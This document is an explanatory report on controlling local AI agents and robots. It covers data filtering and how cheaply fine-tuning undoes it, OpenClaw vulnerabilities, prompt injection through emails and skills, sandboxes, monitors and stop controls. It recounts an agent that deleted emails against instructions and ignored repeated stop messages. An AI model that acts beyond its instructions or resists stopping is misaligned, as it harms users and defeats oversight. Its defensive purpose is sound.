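To send an email, a local model needs agent software, a mail account and a network connection, and somebody controls each of these. The owner can withhold the password, and the mail provider can cap the number of messages per hour, whichever model writes them. This action interface is therefore often the last point at which anyone can still limit a local model.

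Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't prevent every harm. If the model writes a fraudulent letter or dangerous laboratory instructions, a person can copy them from the screen, so only a limit inside the model could help. The owner also usually sets the permissions, which protect the owner from the model's mistakes and from strangers who plant instructions in emails, but don't protect the public from an owner who means harm. A limit on that owner has to be in the model's weights, in another company's service or in hardware.

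### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can bring it out again. In *data filtering*, the developer removes text on a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns about that subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. As a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons, they used related but fairly harmless biology. They worked in four steps:

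1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A program searched all the training documents for these terms. About 92 percent contained too few of them to raise concern and went straight into the training data.
3. The team removed all the flagged documents. For the last phase of training they also tried a milder version, in which a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared about half.
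4. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

Filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute. On questions where the model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models scored about as well as chance, and they lost nothing measurable on unrelated subjects. (The original multiple-choice test was a poor measure, since always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right.)

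The team then tried to teach the models the missing subject, using 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly disabled the added safeguards. A clinic that adapts a filtered model to its own forms is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

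Undoing the data filtering takes little computing power. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of what the model was trained on. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50. Finding good training text may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues say the datasets and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to collect.

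A user can also supply the missing facts in the prompt, without any training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding a safeguard called *circuit breaking*, which disrupts the model's processing of the subject, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

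An agent with web search constantly retrieves text, so this is a serious gap. It may be smaller than it looks, because a person with the same search tool could read the same page without the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. It reports no known direct test of this in large models.

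Filtering training data works better for keeping out facts than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text weren't consistently harder to make toxic than models trained with it. An agent that empties the wrong folder uses ordinary commands that it needs for its work, so developers couldn't filter them out.

### Stronger filters, and what it costs to undo them

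Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. These figures measure how little the model had learned by the end of training, not how much work it would take to teach it the subject later.

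Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured that work. They filtered out medical documents and then used some of them in reverse: after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting medical text. They counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The results for about 1 billion parameters were:

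| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then suppressing the subject after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression during training made the model 20 times harder to retrain than filtering documents alone, compared with only 3 times for the smallest model tested. But training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 processor can perform in less than a minute at the efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume. This retraining doesn't restore everything, since even after a much longer attack, the suppressed model did worse on medical questions than the one trained on filtered documents.

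Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied protein models, which biologists use to predict how proteins behave. Developers often publish the weights of such models. Removing viral proteins from the training data made a 3-billion-parameter model worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but left it about as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. The most expensive skill to restore was filling in hidden parts of viral proteins, which cost $47 to $79 in processor time, while predicting the effects of mutations cost about a third as much. An attacker could download the removed sequences from a public database. Filtering seems to protect best when the removed data is hard to find.

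A developer can also train a model to store knowledge of one subject in a separate part of its parameters, an approach related to the one in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). The developer can then publish the model without that part and offer the full version only to vetted users.

Anyone with open weights, suitable text and about $100 can remove the kind of filter tested so far, and connecting a search tool is enough to get around it. The owner of a locked phone ordinarily can't remove the filter, but can get around it if the assistant accepts outside text.

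A reviewer can't tell from the model file whether the developer filtered the training data. The reviewer can ask for the filter and the number of documents it removed, though O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that companies that mentioned filtering gave no precise details. Next, the reviewer can test the installed build with questions on the subject the filter was meant to remove, first without search and then with it. If the weights are open, the reviewer can also run a short, fixed amount of fine-tuning and see how quickly the score on those questions rises. If training only taught the model to refuse, the score should recover within a few hundred steps.

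### What went wrong with OpenClaw

For software agents, most of the practical experience in 2026 comes from OpenClaw, which was first released in November 2025. *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes how OpenClaw came into wide use with few built-in controls. IMDA notes that it typically uses a hosted model. Without a sandbox, OpenClaw has the same privileges as the account that installed it, so it can open any file that user can open, including those where it stores its own passwords and keys.

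By late April 2026, a public database listed over 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, more than 10 of them critical. Users also extend the agent by installing *skills*, which are packages of instructions and code. IMDA cites a count of 824 malicious skills on the public marketplace in mid-February.

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines problems that OpenClaw's developers and users reported. The researchers searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 security reports, and kept 162 posts and 180 reports that described concrete problems. They found 521 instances of known software weaknesses in them, most commonly poor access control, exposed data, injected instructions and unsafe execution. One post described an installation with an open control interface, a disabled sandbox and passwords stored as plain text. These accounts are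 not confirmed attacks, and the researchers classified them by software weakness, not by whether the model was local or hosted.

For most of these weaknesses, the model's location makes little difference. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that stored secrets and broad privileges turn ordinary software flaws into real actions. An attacker can get in through an open control interface wherever the model runs. Moving to a local model does remove one risk, that the agent will send private files to a model provider without the user noticing.

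People who run local models don't necessarily limit them more carefully. A reviewer at Tom's Guide let agents running on a local 27-billion-parameter model go through his email and calendar. His four rules for managing them cover supplying documents, writing precise prompts, praising good work and building up a memory, but none limits what the agents may do.

### Isolating a laptop agent

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises treating OpenClaw as untrusted code and keeping it off ordinary work and home computers. It recommends that anyone who still wants to try it use a separate or virtual machine, with accounts made for the agent and no sensitive data. This advice applies to both local and hosted models, but it is harder to follow with a local one because a virtual machine takes up memory that the model needs.

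In *The Sandboxed Local Agent*, Winkler used the sandbox built into macOS, rather than a virtual machine, to confine an agent that uses a local model on a Mac. The agent can read and write in one working folder and contact the model, which runs as a separate program on the same computer. Everything else starts out blocked, and the owner adds permissions one at a time. The sandbox still shares the core of the operating system with the owner's other programs, so a serious flaw there could let the agent escape. Running the agent on a spare laptop would separate it better from those programs.

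Running the model locally makes an agent's network access easier to limit. An agent with a hosted model needs a connection to work, while Winkler's local agent needs none. Winkler also explains how to block the look-ups that turn website names into addresses, since these can leak data. For example, a look-up for "4417.example.com" gives the number 4417 to whoever runs example.com. For an agent that does need the internet, IMDA recommends sending all its traffic through a *proxy*, a separate program that controls which services the agent may contact and how often.

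A list of allowed actions restricts an agent only as much as its broadest entry does. "Move a file to the archive folder" is a narrow permission, but if the same list also lets the agent run any Python program, the other entries are nearly pointless.

The passwords an agent uses also need limits. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that a permission the user grants once may stay valid in later sessions, for actions the user never expected. IMDA recommends that the agent send its request with a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with a real credential that works only briefly and for a single purpose. The agent can still misuse its access during that time, but it can't leak the password because it never receives it.

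Caps limit how much damage an agent can do before someone notices. If an agent can send at most 10 messages an hour and the owner checks every eight hours, at most 80 bad messages go out between checks. Spending caps work the same way, but the owner of a local model should also cap the number of steps, because a model that keeps repeating itself can run all night and the only added cost is electricity. With a hosted model, the provider's bill or usage limit would eventually stop it.

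Restoring an earlier state can undo harmful changes that the other limits fail to prevent. Microsoft notes that a backup of OpenClaw's workspace folder preserves its working state without the passwords, while a backup of its whole directory is riskier to keep because it includes them. SeClaw, a security-focused variant of OpenClaw, can return to earlier snapshots. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), SeClaw has 8 of 11 recommended defences, though it is safer partly because it does less.

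Another option is to run the agent in a virtual machine and delete it after each task. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes a version from the network company Cloudflare that does this with small virtual machines, instead of running the agent software on the user's laptop. However, it keeps some data between restarts, and malicious instructions could survive in that data. IMDA gives an example of two stored notes that look harmless separately but are harmful when the agent follows both. One tells the agent to gather financial data in one place, and the other tells it to copy any gathered data to an outside backup.

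### A permission table for email and files

For a laptop agent that sorts files and answers email, a cautious owner might start with these settings:

| Action | Setting | Who or what enforces it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | One working folder | Sandbox | Try to open a dummy file elsewhere |
| Change or delete files | The same folder, with hourly snapshots | Sandbox; snapshots under another account | Delete a dummy file and restore it |
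| Read email | A separate account that receives only selected mail | Mail provider | Try to open a message in the main account |
| Send email | After approval, at most 10 an hour | Proxy | Send one without approval, then approve 11 |
| Use the internet | Mail server only | Proxy | Try to reach a test website |
| Install skills | Blocked | Sandbox | Try to install a harmless one |
| Spend money | A prepaid card with a small balance | Card issuer | Try a payment above the balance |

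Sending has a stricter setting than reading because of how the permissions combine. An agent that can read private files, read emails from strangers and send messages can leak a file if a stranger's email tells it to. Removing any one of these permissions prevents this kind of leak. If the agent writes drafts and a person sends them, the leak can happen only when the person approves a draft without reading it. IMDA recommends having the surrounding system enforce approval, because an instruction in the prompt can fail or get lost in a long task.

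The laptop's owner can remove most of these limits, and so can malware that has the owner's password or an agent that can edit its own settings. The settings should therefore belong to an account the agent can't use. On a company laptop, an administrator can hold that account. On a locked phone, the operating system enforces app permissions. The owner can grant those permissions but can't ordinarily remove the system that checks them. Even the owner can't override the limits set by the mail provider and the card issuer.

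A reviewer should check that the limits are active by attempting what they forbid. IMDA warns that a rule in the settings may have no effect because another part of the system ignores it. The reviewer should run the forbidden command directly inside the sandbox as well as asking the agent to open a forbidden file, because the model may decline or fail at the task even when the sandbox is switched off. Winkler's tests include less obvious routes, such as the clipboard, the screen, and a link in the permitted folder that points outside it. An update can change any of this, so the tests are worth keeping as a script.

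### Caps on a robot's speed, force and workspace

A robot's equivalent of a working folder is the space its arms may enter. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando, who works at Panasonic, argues that the output of a vision-language-action model (VLA) should be "a proposal, not a command". Each proposal includes limits on speed, force and forbidden zones, and expires after a set time, such as 500 milliseconds. A controller on the robot can always stop the movement. Ando presents this as a plan and reports no experiments. The humanoid in the trials by Chen and colleagues moved in chunks of 1.6 seconds, so with a 500-millisecond expiry its software would have to recheck each chunk several times during the movement.

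A speed cap is a simple way to greatly reduce the kinetic energy of a robot arm. That energy is half the arm's moving mass times its speed squared, so an arm with 5 kilograms of moving mass carries 2.5 joules at 1 metre per second and about 0.16 joules at a quarter of that speed. The controller can enforce the cap using joint sensors alone, without recognising anything in the room.

The safe level for a force cap depends on what the robot is holding. A push of 50 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres of a padded hand is firm but probably harmless. The same push through a knife tip of 1 square millimetre produces 1,000 times the pressure. A builder can lower the force cap for each tool, or keep knives out of the robot's reach.

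### A simple controller that can overrule the model

In the *two-controller design*, a learned model operates the machine while a simple, verified controller is always ready to take over. The design is useful because engineers can prove a good deal about a short program that only brakes, but little about how a network with billions of parameters will move an arm.

A switch checks many times a second whether the simple controller could still stop the robot within its limits if it took over now. If the model's next movement would make that impossible, the switch hands over control. It has to act before the robot reaches a limit, because the robot keeps moving while the switch reacts and the brakes slow it down. Suppose a hand moves at 1 metre per second towards a forbidden zone, the switch takes 0.05 seconds, and the brakes slow the arm by 5 metres per second every second. The hand travels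 5 centimetres before braking begins and another 10 before it stops, so the switch has to act at least 15 centimetres away. If the hand's speed is capped at 0.25 metres per second, 2 centimetres are enough.

A *control barrier function* makes smaller corrections. It is a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit, such as the distance from the hand to the forbidden zone. The controller permits only movements for which

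dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. In words, the closer the hand is to the zone, the more slowly it may approach.

With α = 2 per second, a hand half a metre from the edge may approach it at up to 1 metre per second. The limit falls to 0.2 metres per second at 10 centimetres and to zero at the edge. If the model proposes 0.6 metres per second at 10 centimetres, the controller reduces the approach to 0.2 and leaves any sideways movement alone. The controller picks the permitted movement closest to the one the model proposed, so the robot can often finish its task.

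The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. The arm in this example has to be able to slow by 2 metres per second every second, which it may not manage with a heavy load. The distance measurement also has to be accurate. Joint sensors measure the distance to a fixed zone well, but measuring the distance to a person depends on cameras or other sensors that can miss someone. Live monitoring has to handle those cases.

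### When the movement is safe and the action isn't

Suppose a care robot takes the wrong box of tablets from a shelf and hands it to a patient. The robot's hand moves at 0.1 metres per second, presses with 3 newtons and stays far from every forbidden zone, so the action passes every check.

Stricter caps would slow the robot but wouldn't stop it from handing over the wrong box. The controller works with positions, speeds and forces, and none of these depends on what is in the box or who should take it. A model that interprets the scene might detect the mistake, but such models are unreliable. Adding a limit that uses the information the controller lacks is safer. A scanner could compare the box with the prescription before the robot's hand is allowed to close on it, or a dispenser could release only the dose that is due. Ando's proposals include a field for this, which can require a person's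 approval before the robot moves.

Who can remove a physical limit depends on where it is. If a speed cap is a number in a settings file, anyone with access to the robot's computer can change it. If it is in locked software on a separate processor, only the maker or someone who breaks the lock can change it. If the limit is a metal stop or a weak motor, removing or replacing it takes tools. For robots that use Google DeepMind's on-board model, the builder chooses where to put these limits.

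A reviewer can test the caps without the VLA by sending the controller commands just above each one, for example 0.3 metres per second where the cap is 0.25. A separate instrument should measure the speed and force, since a faulty robot may also record its movements wrongly. The reviewer should repeat this with the heaviest load and after any change of gripper. Finally, they should switch off the safety controller and command a small movement. If the arm still moves, the limits could be lost without anyone noticing when the controller crashes or an owner disables it.

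## Watching actions and stopping them in time

A speed cap works even if nobody is watching the robot, but it won't detect a person who has just come round the corner. Similarly, a permission list won't stop a laptop agent from deleting the wrong emails in a folder it is allowed to edit. Catching these problems takes live supervision, either by a person or by a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that checks proposed or ongoing actions and can block or stop them.

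During live supervision, a person or an automated monitor has to detect the problem, decide what to do, send the stop command and bring the system to a halt before the harm occurs. The supervisor therefore has to be fast as well as accurate.

### How far away a robot has to detect someone

Robot safety standards convert the time budget into a distance. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, has a formula for the smallest safe gap between robot and person. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set it out term by term:

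S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes.
- S_r is how far the robot moves while it reacts.
- S_s is how far the robot moves while it brakes.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the calculation uses 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. Suppose the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes evenly to a halt in another 0.3. Then

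S_h = 1.6 × (0.35 + 0.3) = 1.04 m

S_r = 1.0 × 0.35 = 0.35 m

S_s = ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m

and the total is 1.54 metres before the margins C, Z_d and Z_r.

The gap closes at 2.6 metres per second while the robot is still reacting, so a monitor on a remote server that adds 0.5 seconds adds 1.3 metres, for a total of 2.84 metres. That delay is realistic for a remote monitor. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested language models that direct a humanoid and allowed 500 milliseconds for a stop because of the round trip to a hosted model. In a small kitchen, a robot with such a monitor would have to stand still almost whenever someone was there.

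The assumed walking speed is also unreliable in a home. CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010*, a summary of the standard on approach speeds, notes that the standard doesn't consider running, jumping or falling. For a child who runs at 4 metres per second, the distance in the example doubles to 3.1 metres. Slowing the robot shortens the distance in both cases. At 0.25 metres per second, with the same brakes, it needs 0.78 metres for a person who is walking.

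Developers can also use the formula to let a robot work faster. The system in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* locates people with a neural network and raises the robot's speed when they are far enough away. But if the network misses someone, the robot may move at full speed near that person.

### What a 250-millisecond cycle leaves out

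The reaction time of 0.35 seconds may seem long for a modern robot model. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* reports that the first on-device model goes from perception to action in 250 milliseconds. Google's model cards for that model and its successor give no such figure. The 250-millisecond figure also appears in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), but that technical report covers a model whose main network ran in the cloud, so the figure may not apply to the on-device version.

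Even if it does, the robot takes longer to react than the model's cycle. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured delays outside the model on a physical robot: 18 milliseconds in the camera's timestamp, 33 to read out the image, and about 15 between a command and the start of the movement. If the 250 milliseconds include none of these delays, the total is about 0.32 seconds. If a person appears just after the camera takes a picture, the robot can't detect them until the next one. With a new picture every 250 milliseconds, the worst case is about 0.57 seconds, and the distance in the example grows to 2.1 metres.

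Many robots move for much longer before using a new camera image. In *UniLAP* (2026), the VLA responds in about 188 milliseconds, but the arm then completes a whole chunk of movements without using a new image. Each cycle takes about 3.5 seconds, in which a person can walk 5.6 metres. The robot in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) executes 30 predicted steps before it requests more. The developers cut the model's response time from 262 to 154 milliseconds by refining each chunk 2 times instead of 10, but that doesn't help a person who walks into the robot's path after the third step.

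To protect people, then, a robot needs a sensor and a stop mechanism that work during the chunk. Google's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can't do this alone. Parada writes that it can bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, but at one picture per second, waiting for the next one could alone add as much as 2.6 metres. The planner is better suited to dangers that develop slowly, such as a pan left on the stove.

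### What a human reviewer can keep up with

People are slower than any of these systems. Suppose a laptop agent proposes 20 actions a minute and a reviewer needs 15 seconds for each. The reviewer can check 4 a minute, so 16 of the 20 go through unreviewed. If the agent waits for approval instead, it runs at a fifth of its speed.

An hour of the agent's work contains 1,200 actions. The table compares four ways to review them, assuming that 5 percent of the actions are risky enough to select, that the work consists of 12 plans that each take a minute to read, and that a later review covers 100 actions.

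| What the person reviews | Time per hour of agent work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 5 hours | The reviewer stops reading |
| Selected actions | 15 minutes | The selection rule can miss a harmful action |
| Plans | 12 minutes | The agent may depart from the plan |
| A sample afterwards | 25 minutes | Too late if the action can't be undone |

Requiring approval for every action is less strict than it looks, because the reviewer has little reason to stay alert. If 1 action in 500 is harmful, someone who clicks "yes" without reading is right 99.8 percent of the time. An organisation can measure how routine approval has become by mixing in requests that the reviewer should reject, such as one to send a dummy file to an unknown address. If the reviewer approves 8 of 20 such requests, the approval step is catching only about 60 percent of the obvious cases. Response times are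 another sign, since a reviewer who approves a 300-word email in two seconds has not read it.

Requiring approval only for actions that can't be undone is a reasonable compromise. The agent can then read and draft freely, but needs approval to send, pay or permanently delete. Whether a command needs approval has to depend on everything it does, because one line of code can delete a thousand emails and still count as one action. Approving a plan works only if software compares each action with it and blocks any that don't match.

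The owner can also give a reviewer more time to reverse the agent's mistakes, for example with a proxy that holds outgoing mail for ten minutes or a rule that turns every deletion into a move to the trash.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting them anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and described her screenshot, in which she asks at 6:00 pm what is going on, then writes "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it.

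An OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails before Meta's safety director killed its processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A speaker quoted in Ahmed's (2026) *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* said the agent had deleted her entire inbox, which may be an exaggeration.

The instruction to wait existed only as text in the conversation. When a conversation grows too long for the model, agent software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Yue believes compaction removed her instruction because her real inbox was much larger than the test inbox she had used. She isn't certain, and also wondered whether she had missed some leftover instruction to be proactive. She said she had become overconfident after weeks of success with the test inbox.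 This is one person's experience, but it shows how a run of good results can lead even a specialist to supervise less closely.

Her stop messages probably failed for a different reason. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases that abort a task when the user sends one as a separate message. By default, any other message goes to the model at its next step, and the model may continue the task anyway. All three of Yue's commands are on the current list, but at least one was probably missing that evening. The Openclaw Newsletter reports that phrases including "stop openclaw" were added in version 2026.2.24, whose number matches the date of the day after her post.

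The longer list will help anyone who types one of those phrases, but it still doesn't include "Stop deleting my emails", and a user in a panic shouldn't have to guess the right words. The agent apologised and wrote a rule into its memory that it would get approval before acting, but this rule is again only text that the model may lose or ignore.

Neither Windows Central nor Ahmed names the model the agent was using. The same thing could happen sooner with a local model, because a laptop has less memory to hold a long conversation.

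### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is a list of rules. Bajrami and colleagues gave language models five rules for a humanoid robot. Three of the rules were to stop if the camera disconnects, to stay at or below 30 percent of full speed when a person is within 1 metre, and to stop when a person is within half a metre. They then tested the models in sessions of 100 commands with simulated sensor readings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never broke the rules, while GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session.

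They also tried keeping only the latest 20 messages and a summary of the rest, much as OpenClaw's compaction does, but left the rules in place. This reduced other lapses by 42 to 57 percent in all three models. But GPT-4o-mini's violations rose from an average of 3.8 per session to 7.2, so a model can break rules even when they remain in its context.

These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But each of the five rules compares a sensor reading with a fixed number, which a few lines of ordinary code can do reliably. Bajrami and colleagues recommend such code for hard limits, and language models only for judgements like not handing someone a tool blade-first. The numbers in the rules also have to leave the robot enough time to stop. Even at 0.3 metres per second, the robot in the separation example would need about 0.8 metres to stop for a walking person, so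 a rule that stops it at half a metre would act too late.

A developer can train a small classifier to detect problems that no sensor reading captures directly. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained one on recordings of successful and failed robot tasks to estimate the likelihood of failure from the camera image. A second component predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out the proposed action and estimates the risk of that future scene, so the monitor can raise an alarm before the movement begins. A classifier with a billion parameters takes about 1 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter, so it can run on a laptop alongside the agent's model.

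The third kind of monitor is a second reasoning model that checks the first. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a vision-language model uses a series of camera images to judge whether the robot is failing at its task. The robot keeps acting while the model runs, so the result may come too late to prevent a collision. The monitor can still detect slower failures, such as an arm that has been pushing against a closed drawer for half a minute.

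A laptop agent can usually wait a few seconds for a check on its actions, so the main constraint there is memory. On a 32 GB laptop already running a 30-billion-parameter model, a second model of the same size would take nearly all the remaining memory. The owner will be tempted to have one model both act and check the actions, with different instructions for each job.

### Misses and false alarms

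A monitor that outputs a risk score needs a threshold, and choosing it involves a trade-off. With a low threshold, the monitor raises more false alarms. With a high one, it reacts later and misses more failures. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines two measures for comparing robot monitors:

false-alarm rate = share of successful tasks in which the monitor raises an alarm at any point

detection time = average time until the alarm, over the failed tasks in which it raises one

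The second measure leaves out failures that the monitor never detects, so a monitor that quickly catches only the most obvious failures would look excellent. Anyone comparing monitors by these two figures should also ask what share of failures each one misses.

The false-alarm rate is per task, which matters because a monitor makes many checks during each one. If it checks five times a second and is wrong once in 1,000 checks, it raises a false alarm about every 200 seconds. Even a lower rate can be a nuisance when danger is rare. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the others. In 1,000 tasks, the owner sees about 50 false alarms and at most one real one, and will probably start dismissing alarms without reading them.

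An alarm also has to come at a point when stepping in would help. For example, if a robot has already tipped a full glass past its balance point, stopping the arm won't prevent the spill. *RESCUE* (2026) restores a robot to its state at the moment of an alarm and measures whether stepping in would have made the task easier or harder to finish.

Engineers can state failure rates for ordinary safety hardware that are far lower than any measured for AI monitors. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study by Siemens engineers, cites reference values showing that an emergency-stop button and the controller that evaluates its signal together fail dangerously about 6 times in a billion hours. By comparison, ER 2 was right 93.0 percent of the time in Google's test of detecting people nearby.

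The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first figure covers hardware faults, the second covers errors of judgement, and the button still needs a person to press it. A *light curtain*, a row of beams that triggers a stop when interrupted, works without a person or any judgement. However, it protects only the opening where it is installed, and it stops the robot whether a child or a cardboard box interrupts the beams.

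### Monitors that share the model's blind spots

A monitor may miss more of a particular model's dangerous actions than a general test suggests if it learned from similar data and misreads the same scenes. Suppose a robot's model proposes a dangerous action in 1 task in 100. If the monitor misses 10 percent of these actions, as it did in the general test, 1 task in 1,000 ends in an unstopped dangerous action. If it misses 80 percent, the figure rises to 1 in 125, and the monitor stops only a fifth of the dangerous actions.

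A builder who follows Google DeepMind's advice and adds a reasoning model to the on-device VLA could find that both models make the same mistakes. The main network of the original Gemini Robotics was distilled from a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, and The Decoder reports that the first on-device version was also built on a variant of it. If the reasoning model mistakes a glass door for an open doorway, the VLA may have learned to do the same. Google's test results don't show how often this happens, so the builder should collect cases in which the VLA goes wrong and count how many the reasoning model catches.

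An agent and its monitor are most likely to make the same mistakes when one model on a laptop does both jobs. This setup can still help, because a model can sometimes recognise an error when asked about it directly. But an email with planted instructions that misleads the agent may mislead the monitor too. The owner can reduce this risk by showing the monitor only the original request and the proposed command. That is enough information for the monitor to flag a command to forward a tax return when the request was "summarise my inbox".

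### Stopping without causing more harm

A *safe state* is the condition a system goes to when stopped, chosen so that stopping does no harm. For most factory machines, cutting the power is enough. Engineers call this a Category 0 stop. In a Category 1 stop, the machine first brakes under control and loses power only once it is still.

Ding and colleagues point out that a Category 0 stop makes a walking humanoid fall. Its safe state is standing still and balanced, which requires power, working motors and a running balance program. A robot in mid-step has to put its foot down first. If that takes 0.4 seconds, the person in the separation example gets another 0.64 metres closer.

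A work cell built for a Unitree G1 humanoid has a light curtain across the open side and a certified controller that sends the stop command by radio. Its builders could rate the parts up to that command by the usual methods, but not the robot's own response, because the balance program runs on a computer that isn't built for safety functions. If that computer crashes, the robot may fall no matter what the controller sends. Until someone solves this, the cautious choice is to keep people far enough from a walking humanoid that it can't fall on them.

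Standing still isn't always safe either, because a robot that freezes may keep squeezing someone's fingers or holding a pan over a flame. The action proposals that Ando describes therefore include a fallback for each action, such as stopping, retreating, asking for clarification or handing control to a remote operator. A robot that has lost its connection can't hand over control, so it needs a fallback it can carry out alone.

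Stopping software partway through a task can also cause damage. If the owner kills an agent while it is overwriting a spreadsheet, the file may contain the first half of the new version and nothing usable after that. To prevent this, the agent should write the new version to a separate file and replace the old one only when the new one is complete. When it moves photos to another disk, it should copy each one and check the copy before deleting the original, so that an interruption leaves a duplicate rather than a missing photo. Agent software can also offer two stop commands, one that finishes the current step and one that kills everything at once, which is the right choice when the current step is a loop that deletes emails.

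Restarting a robot needs as much care as stopping it. In the Siemens cell, the robot stays still after any safety stop until a person has cleared the area and confirmed it. Google reports that ER 2 halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes by itself once the area is clear. This is convenient, but it also relies on the model to detect correctly that the person has left, and the model may miss a child crouching behind a table.

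### Stop controls that work offline

Yue's messages had to travel from her phone through a chat service to the agent software on her Mac. If any part of that route is down, a message can't stop the agent. The main stop control therefore has to be on the device and work without the network or the model. On a robot, this is a physical button connected to the safety controller. On a laptop, it can be a key combination that makes the operating system kill the agent. The maker of a locked phone can build the same control into the system, where the assistant can't switch it off.

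A stop control also has to stop everything the agent has started. OpenClaw users are told to stop background processes by asking the agent to run a separate command, but an owner shouldn't have to rely on the cooperation of an agent that is out of control. Running the agent and all its programs in one sandbox solves this, because the operating system can then end them together.

If a supervisor watches from another machine, losing the connection should trigger a stop. The usual method is a *watchdog*, a timer that expires unless a regular signal resets it. In the Siemens cell, the humanoid stands still when the timer expires. The timer's length counts towards the reaction time, since the connection may fail just as someone walks in. At the speeds in the example, a watchdog of 0.2 seconds adds about half a metre. A shorter one makes the robot stop whenever the radio signal drops briefly.

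Remote stops are still a useful addition. Withdrawing the agent's access at the mail provider works from any phone and doesn't depend on the agent, so it might have saved some of Yue's emails. It won't stop an agent that is deleting files on the laptop.

Owners can test all this in a few minutes. They start a long task on test files, disconnect the network, use the stop control halfway through and time how long the agent takes to halt. Then they check that no program it started is still running, that every file opens, and that the agent doesn't resume when the computer restarts. For a robot, they repeat the test in mid-step and with a full load, with a dummy standing where a person would be.

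## Keeping records and learning of incidents

After stopping an agent or a robot, people have to work out what it did and why, but the evidence may already be gone. An agent that deletes files can delete its own log, and a robot may overwrite its camera footage within minutes. Makers and owners therefore have to decide in advance what the machine records, how long it keeps the records and who may read them.

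### What an investigator needs

Suppose a laptop agent emails a client's tax return to a stranger. The model may have misread the request or followed an instruction planted in an email. The owner may have approved the message without reading it. The agent software may have switched to another model for that turn, as OpenClaw can, or carried out something other than what the model proposed. Each cause needs a different repair. To tell them apart, an investigator needs:

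- the build, identified by its hash, the version of the program that ran it, and which model handled each step
- the settings, including permissions, standing instructions and the random starting number
- everything the model received, such as emails and tool results, or a robot's pictures and joint readings
- the action the model proposed and, separately, the action the device carried out
- what people did, including requests, approvals and stop commands
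- the time of each event.

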